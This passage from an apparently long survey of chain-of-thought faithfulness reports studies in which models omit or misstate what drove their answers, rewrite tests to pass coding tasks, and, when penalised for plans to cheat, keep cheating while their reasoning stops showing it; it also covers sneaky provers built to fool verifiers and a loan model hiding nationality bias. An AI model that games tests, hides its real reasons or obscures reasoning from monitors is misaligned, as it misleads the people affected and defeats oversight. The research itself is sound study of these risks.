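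Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in 2025. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. They asked each question with and without the hint and counted only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

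*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model family and training predicted this rate better than model size did. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Tests that use only harmful hints may therefore overstate how often a model acknowledges hints in general.

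These percentages also depend on the classification method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The percentages depend even more on whether the reasoning text or the final answer is classified. Across the 12 models, keyword searches found acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

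*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion study, examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A bank that reads the reasoning might notice the influence of a postcode, while an applicant who reads only the answer would not. Keywords are weak evidence of honesty, though, because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it.

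Training can change how often models conceal a hint. Dhoot gave 100 questions, each with a wrong answer planted in its metadata, to versions of OLMo-3 that its developers had released after successive stages of training. When the model followed the hint, it concealed this 43% of the time after training on example responses, and more than half the time after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In 42% of the transcripts Dhoot examined from the later stage, the model had changed constants, signs or arithmetic without saying so, so that its working reached the planted answer. Dhoot tested only one model with one kind of hint, and used another model to classify the transcripts.

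A model's written reasoning can also mention a factor that doesn't change its decision. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged an increased probability in 92–97% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. That may be reasonable, since a higher probability need not change the best decision. But someone who read only the rationales could easily overestimate how much the probability mattered.

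### Text that drives a decision and misdescribes it

Reasoning text that omits the real reason for a decision can still contribute to it, despite what the tests so far might suggest. *Do models say what they learn?*, a 2025 write-up of preliminary research, describes such a case. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5-7B to recommend approving loans for Canadian applicants and rejecting American ones. They rewarded the right recommendation and format, but not the content of the reasoning.

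After about 150 training steps, the model followed the rule on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason, though the words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, typically in a summary of the application. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, expenses exceeded income by $1,090. The model described this as a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American.

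The researchers then took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality. They switched the nationality in the application, kept the original reasoning, and had the model make its recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so nationality mostly affected the recommendations by changing the reasoning the model wrote.

In this case, the text was part of the model's internal reasoning but gave a false account of why one applicant succeeded and another failed. A bank could show a refused applicant the model's actual working, and the applicant would still not learn what had counted against them.

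The experiment used one small chat model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from openly citing nationality. The rule was also so simple that the model could apply it without writing anything. The model never stated the rule before training, so the reward had no such statements to reinforce.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured models' confidence after each reasoning step and likewise found that more influential reasoning was not always more honest. In some of the models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, confidence in a hinted answer rose as the model wrote reasoning that never mentioned the hint. In QwQ-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, confidence in the hinted answer was already high before the first step, even when the text went on to acknowledge the hint, so this more honest text seems to have influenced the answer less.

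A model's reasoning does not always change when its answer does, though it did for the loan applicants. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared 71 pairs of responses in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning steps were usually very similar, and only the final attribution changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed too.

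Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted the hidden influence into the reasoning itself, a method they call Thought Injection. They asked three open reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Normally, the item they tracked, such as Einstein, appeared in more than 99% of the lists. They then started the model's reasoning with a sentence telling it to leave that item out, and let the model continue. Some sentences gave an extreme reason (hatred of humans) and others a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name). Afterwards, they asked the model why the item was missing.

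| Model | Lists with the item, extreme reason | Lists with the item, plausible reason | Admits the extreme reason | Admits the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The first two columns of figures are strong evidence that the models used what was in their reasoning text. The last two columns concern the explanations that models gave when asked afterwards. In these, the models typically replaced the inserted reason with a respectable one, such as wanting a diverse range of fields.

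The low rates of admission are harder to interpret. Chat software often removes earlier reasoning from a conversation, and a model that could no longer see the inserted sentence would have to guess, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. But some answers described the inserted instruction, so the models could evidently still see it at least in those cases. Qwen3-235B also admitted plausible reasons four times as often as extreme ones, which suggests some selectivity. Hao and colleagues counted an admission only if the model both restated the reason and attributed it to its own decision, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

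### When the model cannot do without the text

Many of the clearest failures involve tasks that a model can do without writing. In Anthropic's study, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. The researchers found these paths by building a substitute model with units that were easier to interpret, tracing which units affected which, and checking the result by altering the matching patterns in the original model. One path estimated the total by combining a pattern for numbers near 36 with one for numbers near 60. The other found the last digit using something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

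Claude did all of this before writing the first word of its answer, so its later explanation that it carried the 1 could not have contributed to the sum.

The same study found a case in which Claude did write steps but worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested. The problem required multiplying a cosine by 5, and the user had suggested 4. Claude could not calculate the cosine, so it wrote 0.8, the value that would make the answer 4. The researchers' tracing method showed that the suggested answer influenced that step. The method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these cases may not be typical.

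In a 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Scott Emmons and colleagues proposed a way to reconcile the mixed results. They argued that the failures had come from tasks the models could do without written steps, where the text could be a rationalisation of an answer they had already computed. When a task is too hard to do without the text, the model has to write out its reasoning, where a reader can see it. Korbak and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's need to think out loud from its tendency to do so.

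Dhoot repeated their experiment on 11 models from six families. The models followed simple hints without acknowledging them at well above the baseline rate, but followed hints that required computation at close to the baseline rate. This supports the claim, but a model that ignores a complicated hint has nothing to disclose, so the result shows more clearly that models struggle to use such hints silently than that they report using them. With simple hints, models can rationalise quite openly. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.8 reached answer A and then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D."

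*Unspoken Hints* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash with hints that were either a bare answer or equations that led to one. Both models mentioned the equations far more often than the bare answers.

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) showed that the claim is too broad. They gave models 22 pieces of information about each patient, such as age, sex and laboratory results, and asked them to choose one of ten thyroid diagnoses. They selected cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought, so the results could not be explained by the model already having the answer before it reasoned.

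For each piece of information, they removed it from the description and measured how much less often the model was right. They then calculated

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁,

where p₁ is the share of correct diagnoses with the information and p₀ the share without it. If removing a patient's sex lowered accuracy from 50% to 40%, for example, R would be 0.2, meaning that sex must have contributed to at least a fifth of the correct answers. An honest set of chains of thought should use sex in its reasoning at least that often.

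In Qwen3-8B, R averaged at least 0.19 for the patient's sex and at least 0.24 for a field marked "query on thyroxine". The model almost never used either in its chains of thought. These are minimum estimates, because a factor can influence an answer without changing it.

Bürger and colleagues then checked whether the model had used the missing factor only at the last moment. They took reasoning written without the factor, stopped it where the model's answer had settled, and then put the factor into the description. Adding it at that point produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine, so most of the influence must have come earlier, while the model was writing its reasoning, as it did with nationality in the loan study.

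The necessity claim still holds in a more limited form. A model that cannot get from 37 to 89 without writing 267 will probably write 267. But a patient's sex can slightly influence many steps without having a step of its own. Bürger and colleagues suggest that monitoring will become reliable only where a model needs several consecutive passes to process what the monitor is looking for. They think the 2025 experiments by Emmons and colleagues probably met that condition. Bürger and colleagues tested only harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion weights.

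Credit decisions are unlikely to meet this condition. A model needs very little computation to link a postcode to higher risk, even if it needs a page of text to weigh the rest of an application. Planning a multi-step fraud is more likely to meet it, which may be why developers find complicated misbehaviour in chains of thought more successfully than they find bias.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

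The first version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, in 2025, drew on findings like those of Turpin, Lanham and Chen to warn in general against treating chains of thought as explanations of a model's computation. Barez and colleagues reviewed 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. By the count in their 2026 revision, 21.7% of the papers had methods or safety arguments that depended on treating the text as an account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

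They set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

- Each step must make a difference to the answer.
- The answer must really depend on the reasoning.
- The text must disclose every critical cause.
- The steps should be sound, though Barez and colleagues allow that a faithful account may describe a model's bad reasoning.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) objected that hint tests check only whether the text is complete. A Transformer does many things in parallel, so any readable account of its reasoning has to leave something out. An account that omits a hint may still describe other parts of the reasoning correctly.

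One study repeated the usual hint test on three small models, and the test classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. The researchers then applied other tests to the chains of thought that had failed. Replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. In another test, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed when it wrote no steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought they could test contained at least one step that changed the answer when forgotten.

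They also asked whether the models would mention the hint if they had more chances. For each question they generated 128 chains of thought. If n of these led to the hinted answer and c of the n mentioned the hint, the chance that a random k of them include at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16, though it stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. When the hint was in the metadata or took the form of black squares marking an option, more attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava read the first pattern as incompleteness and the second as closer to real unfaithfulness.

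Faithful@16 separates hints that a model sometimes mentions from hints it almost never mentions, but it can be high even when most chains of thought omit the hint. If 13% of the chains of thought for every question mentioned the professor, faithful@16 would be about 0.9, while a person who read one of them would still have an 87% chance of seeing no mention. Lack of space probably doesn't explain every omission, since Chen and colleagues found that the chains of thought that omitted a hint were usually longer.

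The test with three dots also has a weakness. Mendi and Bent found that removing reasoning can change a model's decisions by disrupting the format, whatever the reasoning contained. Some of the changed answers may therefore be weak evidence that the model relied on the steps.

Zaman and Srivastava's causal analysis is more convincing. They found that a hint can affect the answer partly through a chain of thought that never mentions the hint. The loan and thyroid experiments show the same thing with different methods, so it would be wrong to say that such text has no effect on the answer.

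The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting a hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful, but they do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Barez and colleagues accept in their revision that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and that a faithful text need not include every internal computation. They still require it to include every important cause, and a hint that changed the answer is plainly important.

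What the reader needs matters more than what the omission is called. A developer looking for an arithmetic mistake can use an incomplete text if the model actually used the steps in it. Someone monitoring a model for misconduct needs to see only enough of the plan to recognize it. But if a bank's letter gives income as the reason for a decision and leaves out the postcode that changed the outcome, it misleads the applicant, even if income also counted.

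### Whether having to write reasons changes the decision

Mendi and Bent also measured whether writing a chain of thought changes the decision itself. They could test this with Qwen3-8B because the same weights can answer with or without one. At about 13% of the decision points in their conversations, an assistant could usefully step in, for example to correct a fact.

| Model and mode | Speaks when it should stay silent | Stays silent when it should speak | Overall score (macro-F1, 1 is perfect) |
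|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 98.9% | 2.6% | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 23.2% | 57.9% | 0.536 |
| Qwen3-8B trained to decide directly, no reasoning | 27.6% | 7.9% | 0.620 |
| The same trained model, with reasoning | 62.4% | 23.7% | 0.367 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 47.3% | 31.2% | 0.436 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 73.2% | 18.8% | 0.288 |

The original Qwen3-8B interrupted almost every time without reasoning, but with reasoning it became much more selective and missed more than half of the moments when it should have spoken. The requirement to write first seems to have replaced the model's policy with a different one. GPT-5.1, by contrast, interrupted more often when it had to reason.

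Activations inside Qwen3-8B support this reading. Mendi and Bent trained simple classifiers to predict the model's decision from them. Before the reasoning began, the classifiers scored 0.664, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was hardly better than the 0.631 achieved from the conversation's text alone. After the reasoning they scored 0.976, although by then the activations also reflected the text the model had just written. In the version trained to decide directly, they scored 0.997 before the model wrote any text.

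That version also made the best decisions of the Qwen3-8B models, but it wrote no reasoning for anyone to read. When it was made to reason again, its decisions were worse than those the original model made with reasoning. Mendi and Bent call this a trade-off between capability and the ability to audit a model. Their evidence comes from one set of synthetic conversations. Writing reasons considerably improved the original model's overall score, so the trade-off appears only in comparison with a model specially trained for the task.

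Other studies also found that asking models for reasons changes their decisions, but the direction of the change varied. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) asked models to choose between risky options. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models' choices closer to those of an economically rational agent, but asking for a full mathematical explanation often moved them away again. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), models had to choose the right next step when a user's preferences or constraints left the request unclear. Requiring them to include evidence improved their choices across all the tasks, but in one model it improved decisions about constraints and made those about preferences slightly worse.

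## Rewarding solutions that others can check, 2021 to 2026

A prompt that asks for reasons can change a model's decisions, but the direction of the change is hard to predict. Developers have more control if they build the requirement into training and reward solutions that others can check. Most of this research uses mathematics, where researchers know the right answers and a reader can reject a wrong step without knowing anything about the model. Researchers can therefore measure how much the requirement lowers or raises accuracy.

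### Grading the steps as well as the answer

Outcome supervision gives a model feedback only on its final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two on school word problems, using a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. They measured final-answer error (the share of problems the model got wrong) and trace error (the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step).

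One problem asked how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model worked out that he uses 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get 12. Because 12 is correct, outcome supervision would reward this solution in full.

Uesato and colleagues trained one version of the model to imitate complete solutions written by people, which they count as a form of process supervision. They trained another on those of its own solutions that ended in the right answer. Each version then produced 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with a grader, a second network trained to score solutions. Some graders learned from final answers and others from human labels on each step.

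| What the model learned from | How the researchers chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Answer-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
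| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning from the step-trained grader | Step-trained grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning from the answer-trained grader | Answer-trained grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Supervising the steps had little effect on the answers but a large effect on the steps themselves. The last row is more surprising, because a grader trained only on final-answer labels did as well as one trained on step labels. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a network than working out the answer. They warn that this may be true only in mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. An assistant trained on users' satisfaction, by contrast, might score well by manipulating them.

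The trace error rates are also imprecise, since annotators checked only 200 problems per model and often disagreed. The 12.4% rate would be 2.1% if a trace counted as wrong only when both annotators found a mistake, and 22.8% if one was enough. A lower trace error rate shows only that the text became more correct. Uesato and colleagues note that most of the reasoning may take place in the activations, whatever the model writes.

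Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for process supervision. They worked at OpenAI with a stronger model, based on GPT-4, and harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and for most of these they stopped at the first mistake. A grader learned to estimate the probability p that each step was correct, and scored a whole solution as

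score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Ten steps with a probability of 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of them falls to 0.1, the score drops to 0.08, so a single bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. Shorter solutions also have a slight advantage, since twenty steps at 0.98 score only 0.67.

The researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the solution that the grader scored highest was correct 78.2% of the time. On science and mathematics exams published after the model's training data, the step-trained grader chose a correct solution from 100 candidates 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an answer-trained grader and 61.3% for a majority vote.

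Lightman and colleagues call this a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method, and here the method they considered safer performed better. They reason that most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so a grader learns little from being told that an attempt failed and more from being shown where the first mistake is. They attribute the difference from Uesato's results to scale, because in their experiments a small amount of step labelling did about as well as a large amount of answer checking.

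The two main graders had learned from different sets of solutions, which made the comparison unfair, so the researchers repeated it with smaller graders that all saw the same solutions. The large step-trained grader labelled these solutions in place of humans. Process supervision, which labels each step, still produced a better grader. But the researchers did not use the grader to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their experiments leave open whether a model trained that way would reason differently.

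A grader can also be wrong. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. A solution gave 1/6 as the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents, because it counted only one way for each colour. Two of Bob's six balls are the colour Alice gave him, so the right answer is 1/3, but the grader accepted the solution.

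Such mistakes matter more when a grader supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that models trained directly on step scores can exploit a grader's quirks without reasoning any better. One remedy is to use a program as the grader where possible. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses programs to grade individual steps, and reports that other researchers now train step graders with formal verification tools instead of human labels.

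### The prover-verifier game

Another remedy is to train the grader against solutions designed to fool it. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, took the idea from complexity theory, where a proof can be an exchange between a powerful prover that nobody trusts and a weaker verifier that people do trust. Their game is about yes-or-no questions. Training rewards the verifier for the right answer, and rewards the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is right. The two therefore cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no. A good verifier has two properties:

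- It is complete if, whenever the right answer is yes, some prover can convince it.
- It is sound if, whenever the right answer is no, no prover can.

In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to check that location. When the image had no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most similar patch, and the verifier rejected it.

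Anil and colleagues proved that the verifier should commit to a strategy before the prover does and before seeing the question. If the prover committed first, the verifier could use any information in the prover's messages against it, so the prover would do best to send messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier could choose its strategy after seeing the question, it could adopt the right answer and ignore the prover. They also found that verifiers trained with provers that always cooperated were easy to deceive.

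Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, turned this into a way of training language models to solve word problems. One large model plays both a helpful prover and a "sneaky" one, depending on its prompt. Completeness now means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Neural networks can only approximate either. Training goes in rounds:

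1. The large model writes solutions to problems with known answers, and gets some of them wrong.
2. The verifier, a model with roughly a thousandth of the prover's training compute, learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
3. The prover learns by reinforcement learning to raise the verifier's score, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role.
4. The new solutions, including the deceptive ones, join the verifier's training data. Both models return to their original weights for the next round.

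The reward that worked best depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. Any solution that scores at or below that average earns −1. Solutions that score above it earn the following.

| Role | Correct solution | Incorrect solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | V′ | −V′ |
| Sneaky | −V′ | V′ |

A convincing mistake therefore lowers the helpful prover's reward more than a barely plausible one does. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot as the rounds went on. In an early round, it answered a question about how many of 120 glasses of lemonade were left with several paragraphs on why somebody might sell lemonade. In a later round, it had to split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet between two flatmates, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. It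 laid out every step clearly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it concluded that the flatmates needed four gallons and owed $100 each, when they needed three gallons and owed $75 each.

### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues first trained the large model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose sharply, but it began to solve each problem in several different ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

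In the main human study, 75 people judged whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training, so they could not do well by trusting everything. The researchers had 15,983 judgements after excluding four people who did no better than chance. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds progressed. By the end they did as well as with the model's original solutions, although the model was now much better at mathematics. Nobody had rated solutions for clarity during training, so the improvement came from making them checkable by a much weaker model.

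The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, at about 60% compared with 80%, according to Kim and Lee. OpenAI says the helpful prover kept half of the performance gain. The accuracy lost by training a model to be checkable as well as correct is called the legibility tax.

Lightman's negative tax does not contradict this result. Lightman's step labels helped a grader find correct solutions among many that the model had already written, whereas the requirement in the prover-verifier game changed how the model wrote its solutions, which were also its chains of thought. A model that benefits from trying three methods and comparing the results has to stop doing so if the verifier gives a higher score to one tidy derivation. The tax is therefore some evidence that the requirement changed the reasoning itself, at least the written part. Kirchner and colleagues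 acknowledge that their estimate of the tax may be too high, because a model that could work in one text and justify its answer in another might lose little or nothing.

The method depends on how much weaker the verifier is than the prover. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover's solutions degenerated into repetitive filler. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the solutions were hard to read. The researchers had not tuned these versions carefully, so better settings might help.

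The evidence that people also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes is weaker. It comes from a pilot with only ten participants, who judged the rounds in order over a month and may have been affected by practice or fatigue. All the experiments used school mathematics with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less useful where such answers are expensive or impossible to collect. The method also suits only tasks where people can justify their answers in words. Most people can recognise a friend's face, for instance, but could not write a checkable argument for who it is.

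Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish a legible solution from an explanation of how the model reasoned. A legible solution lets a reader check whether the answer is right, regardless of how the model reached it.

### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues had already suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn its work into a proof. They thought this might also avoid teaching a model to hide its intentions, a risk they associated with any training pressure on the chain of thought. Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026, dividing the work in the same way as REX, the expert system explainer of the early 1990s. Their solver and translator were both versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 7 billion weights, and their verifier had 1.5 billion.

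After the solver was trained and frozen, the translator received the problem and the solver's text and played a game much like Kirchner's. Convincing proofs raised its reward when the solver was right and lowered it when the solver was wrong. A sneaky translator, which saw the correct answer, tried to make the verifier accept a different one. Accuracy on 1,024 test problems was as follows.

| Model | Accuracy |
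|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy, but the design nearly guaranteed this because the prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, which the translator did 99.8% of the time. Making the solutions easier to check was the harder task, and Kim and Lee did not test this on people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

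In the paper's own example, the shorter translation was not better, because it left out a step. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the translation gave 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then "Answer: 168", without showing the addition. Most readers can fill in that gap, but in a harder problem the missing step might be the one they most need to check.

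Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. The prompt also asked the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward did not check whether it had. A translator could therefore replace the solver's lucky guess with a sound derivation, and the translation would still count as perfectly faithful. That might be better for a student, but a developer looking for flaws in the solver would learn nothing about the guess.

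The low score for the ordinary game is also hard to interpret. That model had to write a checkable proof straight away, while the translator could read a full solution first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the lack of a preliminary chain of thought may have been another main cause of the tax. If so, a single model might avoid much of it by working through the problem privately before writing its proof. They did not test this, so their results show that a separate translator can preserve accuracy, but not that one is necessary.

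### Proofs for machines and explanations for people

Mathematicians can now write proofs in Lean, a programming language with a small program, called the kernel, that checks every step and needs no training. According to Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct. As long as the kernel has no bugs, it will reject any invalid proof, however persuasive the writing or clever the prover. A solver that only has to satisfy the kernel does not need to make its proofs easy for people to follow.

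People used proof checkers this way before AI systems did. Thomas Hales wanted to convince the world that his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, was correct, while Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself of one of his own results. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" behind such projects. No mathematician can check every result they rely on, so they tend to trust people they know and reputable journals. A formal proof lets them rely on work by strangers, including AI systems.

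Several companies now produce the proof and the explanation separately. Axiom Math's system translates a problem into Lean and develops the proof there. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that five journals have accepted its proofs, accompanied by articles that people wrote. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes a fast sprint on a set of research problems called First Proof, in which the company passed drafts back and forth between the model that did the mathematics and ChatGPT, which helped with verification, formatting and style. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten open problems, each with a Lean proof and a "chain-of-thought walkthrough", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. The Lean proof establishes the theorem even if the walkthrough doesn't describe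 how Astra found it.

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person still has to read that statement and decide whether it is the conjecture in the paper's title. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a mistake here produces no error, because the result is a true theorem about something else. Checking a one-page statement is much less work than checking a hundred-page proof, but it requires someone who understands the problem.

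In his 2026 slides *Lean*, de Moura argues that formal mathematics is easier to read than an ordinary paper because readers can click through to any definition, and that AI can explain the proofs. He quotes Scholze, who called Lean an assistant in "navigating through the thick jungle" of his own proof. De Moura created Lean and is not a neutral judge, but Scholze's experience suggests that writing for a strict checker can help the writer understand an argument. Swartout had found something similar when he had to state the reasons behind his digitalis program.

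A result that anyone can check may still explain very little. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. One map that has such a determinant but sends two different inputs to the same output is enough to refute it.

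Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a post on 20 July 2026 that he had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with the company's Fable model. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from that post. Checks in the proof assistant Lean appeared the same day, as did one in Isabelle, another proof assistant, by Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

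The mathematician Terence Tao tried to make sense of the map the next day on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He noted that it was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complained that the AI had given no explanation and tried to supply one. They found simple properties that account for which products of the variables appear in the map, but could not explain the numbers that multiply them.

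## Rewarding or penalising the reasoning text, 2025 to 2026

A grader can check a step in a mathematical proof by reading it, but can't do the same for a sentence such as "I'll fix this bug properly", because the model may not do what it says. Training that scores such statements therefore mostly scores how they read. OpenAI tested the effects of this training in early 2025, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that they had been doing some of it by accident.

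### Penalising plans to cheat

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes how OpenAI monitored what was then its most advanced model for cheating while it trained on coding tasks. The model had to add a feature to a program so that automatic tests passed. It found two ways to pass the tests without adding the feature, and they worked on nearly every task. A second model, GPT-4o, caught 60% of these cases when it saw only the first model's actions and final output, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought, which was often as blunt as "Let's hack".

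Baker and colleagues next made the monitor part of the reward for a less advanced model. In each task, the model received a small codebase that failed some of its tests, and it earned a reward if it made every test pass. It could edit the tests, although its instructions prohibited this. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed every test but failed once they undid the model's changes to the tests.

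When the model was rewarded only for passing, it cheated more and more as training went on and wrote openly about its plans. From about halfway through training, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost every case.

The researchers then changed the reward so that an attempt had to pass the tests without setting off the monitor. The model trained this way produced more honest solutions than the first one throughout training and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate. The share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to almost zero, and a person reading the chain of thought could no longer tell that the model was about to cheat.

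In the terms used for the loan model, the penalty produced some replacement and some fabrication. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen only the improvement, because the monitor had stopped flagging cheating. Baker and colleagues knew that some cheating remained because they had designed tasks in which a program could detect it, which is rarely possible in ordinary training.

They also tried using the monitor as a filter. For each task, they let a model make up to 32 attempts and kept the first one that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised model did better, solving more tasks honestly and cheating no more often than the unpenalised model. About a quarter of the way through, cheating rose quickly among the penalised model's accepted attempts but stayed low among the unpenalised model's. By the middle of training, though, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the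 unpenalised model's attempts at a task.

### When a penalty changes behaviour

When training penalises reasoning text that mentions cheating, a model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of these already earns rewards.

| Kind of attempt | Easier task | Harder task | Earns a reward without the penalty | Earns a reward with the penalty |
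|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 30 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Cheats and writes about it | 60 | 90 | Yes | No |
| Cheats without writing about it | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Fails the tests | 8 | 8 | No | No |

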